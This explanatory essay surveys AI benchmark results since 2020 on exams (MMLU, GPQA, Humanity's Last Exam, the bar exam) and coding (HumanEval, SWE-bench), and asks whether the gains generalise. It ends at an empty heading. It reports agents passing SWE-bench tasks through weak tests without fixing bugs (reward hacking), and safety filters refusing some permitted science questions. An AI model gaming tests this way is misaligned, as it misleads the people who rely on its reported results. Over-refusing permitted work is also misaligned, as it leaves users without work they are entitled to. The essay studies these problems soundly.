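# AI progress on coding and exams since 2020, and whether the gains generalise

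## What the tests measure, and four meanings of "generalise"

A language model is a program that produces text, including code, one small piece at a time. In 2020 the best models failed most university-level exam questions and could seldom write a short working program from a description. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, reports that by late 2025 leading models scored over 90% on MMLU, a set of undergraduate-level questions in subjects from chemistry to law, and over 80% on graduate-level science questions. Programs built on these models now submit changes to real software projects, and the people who run those projects accept many of them.

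People disagree about whether such gains generalise, partly because they use the word for several different claims. Telling these claims apart requires some background on how developers train the models and how researchers test them.

### Training

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers collect billions or trillions of examples of text and other content and have the model predict each next piece of text from the pieces before it. The model is a network of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, or weight. After a poor prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more likely next time. Pre-training runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Facts, grammar and programming all help with prediction, so the resulting base model learns a good deal of each, although pre-training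 does not reward it for solving problems.

Post-training then shapes the base model for use. Developers show it examples of good answers and reward answers that human raters prefer. They also use reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked. The model attempts each task many times, a program grades every attempt, and an algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes this kind of reinforcement learning as the dominant post-training method today.

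The reward can be very simple. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives it as 1 for an answer that matches the reference answer and 0 for any other. With code, a suite of unit tests can do the marking: small programs that run the new code and compare what it returns with what it should return. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the whole objective, which in words is to maximise

average reward − β × (drift from the starting model)

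The drift term measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of a reference version, and β sets how heavily the model is penalised for that drift. The guide lists mathematics, code with unit tests, formal logic, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games as suitable domains. The list doesn't include judging whether a program will be easy to maintain or whether a research question was worth asking.

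The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, when models write out long intermediate working before they answer. The training signal is therefore strongest in subjects that are also the easiest to test, so one would expect high scores in those subjects whether or not the gains extend beyond them.

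### Benchmarks, agents and scaffolds

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They treat each one as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. Exact matching was the most common metric, used at least in part by 81% of the benchmarks, while 17% used a language model as judge and 13% used human raters. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

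The choice of questions matters as much as the marking. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest taken without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's success on it would not predict success on problems with harder arithmetic.

Most coding benchmarks grade answers by running unit tests. SWE-bench, for some years the best known, takes bug reports from open-source projects and counts a fix as correct if the tests for the bug now pass and the project's other tests still do.

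For tasks like these, testers usually build an agent, which is a language model run in a loop with tools so that it can act over many steps. It opens files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions is called the scaffold, or harness, and it can change a score substantially. In *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) collected leaderboard results for one older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The model scored between 58.0% and 79.8% across nine scaffolds, and the lowest score came with Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code. The authors work at a vendor, Tessl, and the entries may also differ in other settings, such as how much computation the model could use. Still, scores for the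 same model differed by more than 20 points, so a published score reflects the model and scaffold together.

### Saturation, contamination, construct validity and reward hacking

A benchmark is saturated when top models score so high that it no longer separates them. The standard example is HumanEval, an early set of short programming exercises on which the best models all get nearly the same mark. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation as exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the statistical error expected in that gap. A gap half the size of the error gives 0.78, which counts as high saturation, and a gap twice the size of the error gives 0.02. On this index, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. The index depends only on how close together the scores are, so it can also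 flag a test on which the top models have all stalled at the same middling level. A saturated test may also be a valid one whose task models have mastered.

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid when developers gather text from across the internet, where benchmarks also appear. On GSM8K, for example, scores dropped significantly when researchers substituted similar new questions. Bean and colleagues interpret this drop as a likely sign of contamination.

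A benchmark can be free of both problems and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named for. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examined nine coding benchmarks from the release reports of three leading models of October 2026 (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon). One had too little documentation to analyse. Of the other eight, only two came with an explicit statement of the ability they were meant to measure, and seven relied on a pass rate. A pass rate is fair evidence that an agent can implement a change somebody has described. It has weaker construct validity as a measure of "software engineering", because the job also includes working out requirements, designing systems and reviewing other people's code.

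Reward hacking is getting the score without doing the intended task. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a flaw in SWE-bench that allows it. A function in seaborn, a Python charting library, mishandled missing values in its two inputs, but the unit test covered only the case in which both inputs had them. A patch could therefore pass without fixing the other cases. Agents could pass in this way, without resolving the reported issue, on 5.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the version that human reviewers had screened. If the same thing happens during training, the reward strengthens the shortcut just as it would a real fix. *Soft-SVeRL* calls checkable rewards "reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy", the policy being the model in training. That seems too generous for code, where the reward is only as reliable as the tests.

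### Four claims

"The gains generalise" can mean any of the following.

- Fresh items: the model does as well on new questions of the same kind as on those in the benchmark.
- Other tests: it also does well on differently built tests of the same skill.
- Real work: it does well on actual jobs in the same field, by the standards of the people who need the job done.
- Open-ended work: it does well, in any field, on work with no complete specification and no quick, reliable check of success.

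Generalisation to fresh items is the easiest kind to check. Researchers write new questions after the model's training data ends, mark the answers in the same way and compare the scores. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a model gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions, it should get about 95% on another sample from the same source. In practice a remade test is never quite the same. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, the models kept their ranking but their accuracy changed a good deal. Rankings are therefore safer to carry over to a new test than percentages, though the paper adds that even rankings hold steady only among models with the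 same training data.

For other tests, the useful evidence is agreement between tests that measure the same skill but differ in format and marking scheme. The coding benchmarks that Berndt and colleagues examined are poorly suited to this because nearly all of them score by pass rate. A model that does well on several may have the broad skill, or may only be good at whatever unit tests can detect.

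Measuring how well AI does real work requires evidence from the people who use the result. In software, that means whether they accept a pull request (a proposed code change that someone must merge before it enters a project), whether they later have to undo it, and how long the job took with and without the model. Gorinova and colleagues cite a dataset of 456,000 pull requests by agents in which projects accepted between 35% and 64%, while headline scores on SWE-bench Verified are above 70%. But a low acceptance rate can reflect reluctance to take AI contributions as well as bad code. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) lists the reasons maintainers gave for closing contributions they had marked as low-quality AI output. Some were faults, such as a wrong fix or code that would not build. Others were a principled refusal to review AI-written code, or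 just that the code looked AI-written. In most cases, the maintainer left no comment.

Open-ended work is the hardest of the four to test, because a benchmark needs a scoring rule and open-ended work by definition has no quick and reliable one. Evidence would have to come from expert judges who do not know who did the work, from results months later, and from many fields, including ones where developers had no automatic check to train on. High scores on checkable tasks are evidence of ability at open-ended work only if the gains transfer, meaning that the model also improves on tasks it was not trained or tested on.

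### A bug fix that passes its tests and fails review

*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which some of the claims can be true while others are false. An agent received a bug report from Django, a web framework, and wrote a patch that passed the entire test suite. One line of the patch checked a true-or-false value with the command assertTrue, where Django's documentation requires assertIs. A maintainer could reject the patch for breaking that convention.

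The maintainer's objection does not weaken the claim about fresh items. Patches were scored by unit tests, which this one passed, so the objection is no reason to expect a lower pass rate on the next Django bug. Contamination could still undermine the claim, because the original fixes are public, but that needs a separate check.

Whether the claim about other tests holds depends on how the skill is defined. It holds if the skill is repairing faulty behaviour, but if the skill is software engineering, a test of project conventions also measures it, and agents do much worse on that test. Dang and colleagues built one by turning 823 rules from the documentation of 12 projects into small checking programs. They then ran four models with two scaffolds on 500 tasks. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fixed 93% to 94% of the bugs but followed only 61% to 64% of the rules that applied. Across all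 runs, the agents broke 43.1% of the applicable rules. The exact figure is uncertain because the study did not include the strongest models of late 2026 and human reviewers accepted 87% of a sample of the checking programs.

The rejection weakens the claim about real work, because the job was to get a change into Django and the change did not get in. A single rejection is little evidence of how often this happens. The best evidence on that comes from the research organisation METR (2026). Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for inconsistent reviewing, because the same maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that had already been merged into the projects. The reasons for rejection included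 poor style, broken conventions, failure to fix the bug and damage to other code. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and the agents had one attempt, with no chance to respond to review as a human contributor would. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a fundamental limit on what the models can do.

The episode says almost nothing, in either direction, about open-ended work. A bug report with a test suite is close to the opposite of open-ended, and so is Django's rule, which is written down and which a few dozen lines of code can check. Developers could add such checks to the reward in training. An agent would still have to look the rules up, because they conflict between projects. Django requires an issue number in the message that accompanies a change, and Flask, another web framework, forbids one. Agents that were told where the rules were, and told to read them,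 looked for them in only 28.9% of runs. Of the 1,759 rules that Dang and colleagues first extracted, 770 concerned things that a program could not inspect. Those rules are closer to what makes work open-ended, and the 43.1% figure excludes them.

### Exam scores in people and in models

When someone passes an exam, employers infer many abilities that the exam did not test. Someone who passes the bar exam, for example, can presumably also read a client's letter and knows not to make up court cases. These abilities tend to occur together in people, and the exam's usefulness depends on that.

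Mancoridis and colleagues make this argument precise. A person who misunderstands a concept does so in one of a few structured ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake. An exam works because only a person with the right concept can answer all of those questions. The same inference holds for models only if they can misunderstand concepts in the same ways people can. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time, but after a correct definition they failed about 40% of the time when they had to produce an example. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not. Those failure rates are for old models, but the condition for inferring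 understanding from exam answers applies to any model.

Psychologists have a formal version of the same condition, which Sühr and colleagues apply to AI. They model the answer to each test item as

answer = baseline + loading × trait + noise

where the loading says how strongly the item reflects the hidden trait. Test designers estimate these numbers from a sample of people. If the baseline or the loading differs for language models, the same score no longer indicates the same amount of the trait. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found a break of this kind in tests of sexism, racism and moral attitudes. In people, scores on such tests go along with behaviour. In the models the correlation was weak, and sometimes negative.

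Abilities in models are related. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found only positive correlations between benchmarks, although the correlation between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was only 0.04. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the common factor in such results may be little more than the size of the model and the amount of its training data.

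Even if scores on different tests are strongly correlated across models, an employer can conclude only that a model ahead of its rivals on one test is probably ahead on another, not how good any of them is at the job. With human lawyers, employers can judge what passing the bar exam implies about job performance because they have long experience with people who passed it. In 2025, after language models had already passed the bar exam, a US judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had made up.

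## Written exams, from MMLU in 2020 to Humanity's Last Exam

Comparing language models with people who sit exams became common with MMLU. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced the test in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) because models kept reaching human level on new language tests within about a year of release. Many of those tests covered things almost every child can do, whereas MMLU covers subjects that people have to study.

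### MMLU

MMLU has 15,908 multiple-choice questions with four options each, in 57 subjects ranging from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam.

The human scores on MMLU are weak baselines. Crowd workers with no special training got 34.5%. The expert score of 89.8% is an estimate, and no group of experts took the whole test. Where they could, Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th-percentile score on the original exam, which is about 87% for medical licensing, and made an educated guess for the rest.

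In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%. Its three smaller versions did about as well as guessing. The best score, 48.9%, came from UnifiedQA, a much smaller model trained on other question-answering data. GPT-3's scores varied widely by subject, with 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry. It could state the order of operations but gave 3 as the value of (1 + 1) × 2.

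By March 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla had scored 67.6% on MMLU (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022), already above what forecasters had expected for June 2023. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives later scores of 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Developers then largely stopped reporting MMLU scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so Lee puts the highest score a model could legitimately get at around 93%. This limit is approximate because a model can match a wrong answer key by luck, but a score well above 93% would suggest that the test questions were in the model's training data.

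### GPQA

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA in late 2023, aiming for questions that a web search would not answer. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 of them, again with four options each. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they identified in retrospect. It also reports that skilled people from other fields scored 34%, although they had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour on average.

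Developers usually quote results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. Wrong answer keys are less likely in this subset because two experts independently reached the same answer. But the checkers can't serve as a human baseline, since selecting the questions they got right guarantees them a score of 100%. In 2024, OpenAI recruited new experts with PhDs, who scored just under 70%.

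GPT-4 got 39% on Diamond when the benchmark came out. In September 2024 OpenAI reported about 78% for o1, an early model trained to write out long reasoning before answering. In November 2025 Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. At that level the sampling error on 198 questions is about two percentage points, so the test can hardly separate a model at 91% from one at 94%. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis now treats GPQA Diamond as a legacy test, along with MMLU-Pro.

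### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI responded to this saturation with Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE. It has 2,500 questions, some with images, and most require a short written answer rather than multiple choice. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly researchers and academics, wrote the questions, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models, and questions that the models failed went on to expert reviewers. The organisers later removed questions that models with web search could answer, according to Scale Labs, the company's research arm. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, in January 2026. The 2025 paper gives no human score for the whole exam, and measuring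 one fairly would take specialists in a very large number of fields.

The best score on the full set in early 2025 was 8.0%, by o1. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 13.4%, but only on the text questions, because it could not read images. Scores were this low partly because the filter had removed the questions that models of the time could answer, so the scores are weak evidence of how such models would have done on an ordinary sample of expert questions.

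Scores have risen quickly since then. According to Lee, Google's Gemini 3.1 led at the start of April 2026 with 44.7%. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the same spring, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and code execution, according to a summary on the web page *Humanity's Last Exam*. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

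The rise from 8% to 74.2% compares o1 without tools to a later model with them. Tools raised Mythos Preview's score by about eight points, so most of the gain probably comes from the models themselves. Web access also lets models cheat by finding online discussions of HLE questions. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam and had another model review the transcripts. If Anthropic confirmed that an answer came from such a discussion, it marked the answer wrong.

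Safety filters distort scores in the other direction. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 in June, the filters sent about 8% of tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Most of these were science questions, including some from GPQA and HLE. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 53% on HLE despite refusing 9% of the questions. A released model's score can thus depend on which questions its developer allows it to answer.

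### How many of HLE's answers are wrong

Selecting questions that models fail also selects questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong key, and that models can answer 80% of the sound ones. The models will "fail" nearly all the faulty questions, because correct reasoning gives a different answer from the key. The filter then keeps about 5 faulty questions and 19 sound ones, which raises the faulty share from 5% to 21%. Human reviewers could have caught the errors, but the organisers did not require them to verify a worked solution in full if that would take more than five minutes.

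Estimates of the error rate vary widely. FutureHouse, a research lab that builds AI for science, concluded in July 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. Phan and colleagues responded with their own review, in which experts disagreed with 15.4% of answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues, a team at Alibaba, reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 as released, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. A revision might concern the wording or the worked solution, and some questions lay outside the reviewers' expertise, so these figures do not mean that three-quarters of the answers were wrong. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong.

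The most detailed audit covers only physics. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had Yale faculty and graduate researchers examine 98 HLE physics questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol got wrong on every attempt. The reviewers judged 86 faulty. On four others, the automatic grader had marked a correct answer wrong, which leaves eight real mistakes. Excluding the faulty questions raised the model's average score from 47.3% on 202 questions to 78.7% on the remaining 116.

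Dropping 86 questions on which a model scores zero would by itself lift its score from 47.3% to about 82%, so the rise is not separate evidence, and the result depends on whether the physicists were right about those 86. The audit was also one-sided, because nobody checked the questions that the model was marked as getting right. Still, specialists reviewed questions in their own subfields, and they found the same problem in five other physics benchmarks. On one of these, PHYBench, a rule-based grader gave no credit for the answer P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18.

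Some of the remaining mistakes will be familiar to examiners. On one question, GPT-5.6-Sol found the three quantities it needed, 48, 16 and 128, in all four attempts, but each time added their reciprocals instead of the quantities. Ansari and colleagues do not take the corrected scores as evidence that models can do physics research. They tried GPT-based agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, and by September 2026 the agents had not fully solved any of them, although similar agents had solved open problems in mathematics.

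HLE's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions. Under Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, models get one attempt at each question, without tools, and a language model compares the answer with the key. The firm measured 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026. This score isn't comparable with the 74.2% for Fable 5.2, a different model that took the original questions with tools.

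### New questions in an old format

Unlike faulty answer keys, which lower scores, memorised questions make models look better than they are. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI tested for memorisation by having people write roughly 1,200 new problems, without help from AI, to match GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They called the new set GSM1k and checked that it matched GSM8K in how often people solved the problems, how many steps the solutions took and how large the answers were. They kept the new problems private so that developers could not train on them.

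The worst-affected models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k. Some model families, including Microsoft's Phi and those of the French company Mistral, showed a drop at almost every size. The strongest models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for direct evidence of memorisation by measuring how readily each model would generate the text of GSM8K's own questions. Models that did so more readily tended to have larger drops, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. Memorisation therefore explains part of the drop, though perhaps not most of it. Developers may also have trained on data that resembled GSM8K without containing it.

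Contamination had inflated some scores, but even the affected models solved many problems they could not have seen, and the strongest models' gains carried over well to fresh problems. This evidence covers only short arithmetic problems, though. Nobody has shown that the same holds for HLE, where the subjects are more obscure and a single remembered fact can decide an answer.

Another approach is to test the same ability several times. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that people find easy, in groups of four closely related versions. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and related versions. Much of that gap is to be expected,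 since four independent answers that are each 97% reliable will all be right only 89% of the time. The gap still matters to anyone who needs every answer to be right, and an exam average does not show it. Across the 18 models tested, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the weakness is less marked in text.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The public most often hears about exam results as comparisons with human candidates. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported a score of 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, the licensing test for lawyers in most US states. OpenAI said this was around the top 10% of test takers, while the previous model, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%.

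A percentile is the share of some group that scored lower, so it depends on the group. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024), Eric Martínez found that GPT-4's score of 298 is close to the 90th percentile when compared with February results in Illinois. Many people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and these repeat candidates score well below candidates overall. Martínez recalculated the percentile against other groups, both for the whole exam and for the written part alone.

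| Comparison group | Whole exam | Written part |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | near the 90th percentile | not given |
| July candidates | below the 69th | about the 48th |
| First-time candidates | about the 62nd | about the 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about the 48th | about the 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. Compared with people who went on to qualify as lawyers, it did poorly on the written part, but its multiple-choice answers brought its overall score up to average. The written part, in which candidates analyse a set of facts or draft a document such as a memo, is closer to legal work than choosing between four options.

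The lower figures have weaknesses too. Martínez had to estimate the last two rows from summary statistics and assumptions about how scores spread around the average. He reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the original testers had graded the essays, so the written percentiles could be too high or too low. The score of 298 was still a clear pass in every state that uses the exam. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the mistake in the comparison is easy to repeat with any model, because a developer can pick the comparison group after seeing the score.

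### Medical knowledge in the hands of the public

Models also did well on medical licensing questions, and health services began to consider them as a source of advice for patients. Andrew Bean, who was first author on the review of 445 benchmarks, led an Oxford team that tested this use directly. They published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*.

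Doctors wrote ten scenarios about people who fall ill at home. For each one, a participant had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The team randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they normally would, often a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

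| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using a model | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

Participants given a model did no better than the control group on either measure. They were randomly assigned, so differences between the people in the groups are unlikely to explain this result.

The transcripts show that participants often left out symptoms the model would have needed. Models frequently mentioned a relevant condition alongside others, but participants did not always recognise it or include it in their final answer. An exam question avoids both problems because it supplies every relevant fact, and the examiner marks the model's answer rather than a person's interpretation of it. The team also had language models play the patients, which is a cheap way to test a medical chatbot,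 but the results did not predict how real people did.

A high score on a medical exam is therefore good evidence of medical knowledge, but not that the public will benefit from it. On their own, the models named a relevant condition almost every time but chose the right course of action only a little more than half the time, so the users did not cause all of the difficulty. All three models date from 2024. A stronger model may ask for the missing symptoms and give one clear recommendation, but only another trial with real people could show that it helps. The study also used written scenarios with healthy volunteers, who may describe an illness less well than someone who has it.

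## Coding tests, from HumanEval to the retirement of SWE-bench Verified

A computer can grade a coding answer by running the program and checking whether it works, so two very different programs can both get full marks. Coding questions therefore don't need the kind of answer key that caused so much trouble on Humanity's Last Exam. But someone still has to write the tests that define what counts as working, and most disputes about coding scores have been about those tests.

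### HumanEval and pass@k

Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced HumanEval in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), alongside Codex, a version of GPT-3 further trained on public code. HumanEval has 164 short, handwritten Python problems. Each gives the model the opening line of a function and a description of what it should do, and the model has to write the rest. Unit tests then check the result.

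Models choose each piece of text partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Chen and colleagues therefore reported pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes the tests. Testers generate n attempts at a problem, count the c attempts that pass, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The bottom of the fraction counts every possible group of k attempts, and the top counts the groups that contain only failures.

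Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and 3 pass. Pass@1 is then 3/10, or 30%. There are 252 possible groups of 5 attempts, and 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. The benchmark's score is the average over all its problems.

The same ten answers give 30% or 92%, depending on k. The higher figure is relevant to someone who can tell which of the five programs is right without reading them all, for example because they already have a thorough set of tests. Later coding benchmarks mostly report pass@1.

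HumanEval is now saturated, and its problems have been on the internet for years. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python exercises. The study found performance gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the problems that most resembled a model's training data and those that least resembled it. Difficulty may explain part of this, since problems with many near-copies online are probably easier.

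### How a SWE-bench task works

Each HumanEval problem involves writing a single standalone function, but working programmers spend much of their time changing existing programs. In 2023 Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench to test that kind of work. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs.

Each task starts from a bug that somebody has already fixed. In one case, a user had reported that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break. The fix replaced the symbol `$` with `\Z` in two patterns that usernames have to match, because in Python `$` also matches just before a final line break. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how such a fix becomes a benchmark task. In outline:

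1. The makers find a merged pull request that resolved a reported issue and came with tests.
2. They restore the project's code to its state just before the fix.
3. They run the tests with and without the human fix, known as the gold patch. Tests that fail without it and pass with it will show whether a model has fixed the bug. Tests that pass both times will show whether the model has broken something else.
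4. The model gets the text of the issue and the old code, but not the tests, and writes its own patch.
5. Software applies the patch and runs both groups of tests. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

In the username case, a model could change the pattern differently and still pass. On some other tasks, a different solution can fail because developers wrote the tests to check one particular fix to their own project and had no reason to allow for others.

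### From 2% to 80.9%

When SWE-bench appeared, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of its issues, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on the use of AI agents in companies. *The End of Code Review* (2026) gives about 1.7% for GPT-4 when a search program chose which parts of the code to show it. A scaffold called SWE-agent, which let the model search, open and edit files itself, raised that to about 12.5%.

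In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a smaller version of SWE-bench meant to exclude unfair tasks. Experienced engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, with three engineers on each, and looked for vague descriptions and tests that would reject correct fixes. They kept 500 tasks. The best systems scored above 50% on this version by late 2024 and above 70% by late 2025. In the six months before February 2026 the top score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%.

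These figures don't form a single curve, because the tasks and scaffolds changed along with the models. Claude 2's 1.96% comes to 45 solved tasks. Even if Verified's 500 tasks had included all 45, the change of tasks would have raised Claude 2's score to only 9%.

Scaffolds have a larger effect. Scores jumped with the introduction of SWE-agent, and Gorinova and colleagues cite differences of 4 to 10 points on Verified between standard and custom scaffolds running the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. The research group Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that scores in its own runs improved significantly in February 2026, after it upgraded its scaffold, test environment and token limits. Even so, the size of the overall rise in scores is hard to explain without much better models, since GPT-4 had a good scaffold in SWE-agent and still failed seven tasks in eight.

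### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and OpenAI examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It selected 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every issue they raised.

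The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on a detail of the implementation that the description did not specify.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not mention.
- The other 5.1% had assorted problems.

One task of the first kind came from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue was a request to show type information in diagrams. The human fix happened to add a function called get_annotation, which the tests loaded by name. A model could produce correct diagrams and still fail because it had given its function a different name. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three bugs, and the tests covered all three, but the description given to models covered only one.

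The 59.4% covers only tasks that a model had failed, and as with Humanity's Last Exam, such a sample will contain a high share of bad questions. The reviewers found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass those fairly, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, only three points above the record at the time. Epoch AI had previously estimated an error rate of 5% to 10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

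OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. The tests for those tasks are unlikely to be unfairly strict, but they may be too lenient. Gorinova and colleagues cite a study by Wang and colleagues of patches that SWE-bench had counted as successful, which found that 7.8% failed other tests written by the projects' developers and 29.6% behaved differently from the human fix. A difference in behaviour isn't always a mistake, so 7.8% is the safer estimate of wrongly accepted patches.

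OpenAI also found that models had seen the answers. Its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible from the description alone. The tests for one of these, from Django, required a parameter named edit_only, which the description did not require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

To see how common this was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the gold patch and could vary its approach. A judge model rated how much specific information the responses contained, and a second judge checked the worst cases to make sure GPT-5's prompts had not revealed the answer. All three models could reproduce the fix or the exact wording of the issue for some tasks. Gemini reproduced both the issue and the change from `$`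 to `\Z` in the username task when given only the task's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment from a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library.

OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks that each model could recall, and Ganhotra notes that it did not release its verdicts on individual tasks either. A model could also have learned the fixes without seeing the benchmark, by reading the current code of Django and Astropy, which has long included them. But that doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Liang and colleagues, who found that leading models reproduced gold patches far more often than comparable code from outside the benchmark.

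OpenAI concluded that further gains on SWE-bench Verified would mostly reflect exposure to the benchmark, so it stopped reporting the score and asked other developers to do the same. The evidence supports that conclusion for the last few points below the ceiling. Exposure is a much weaker explanation for the whole rise since 2023, because the fixes were already public when Claude 2 solved 2% of the tasks.

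### SWE-bench Pro

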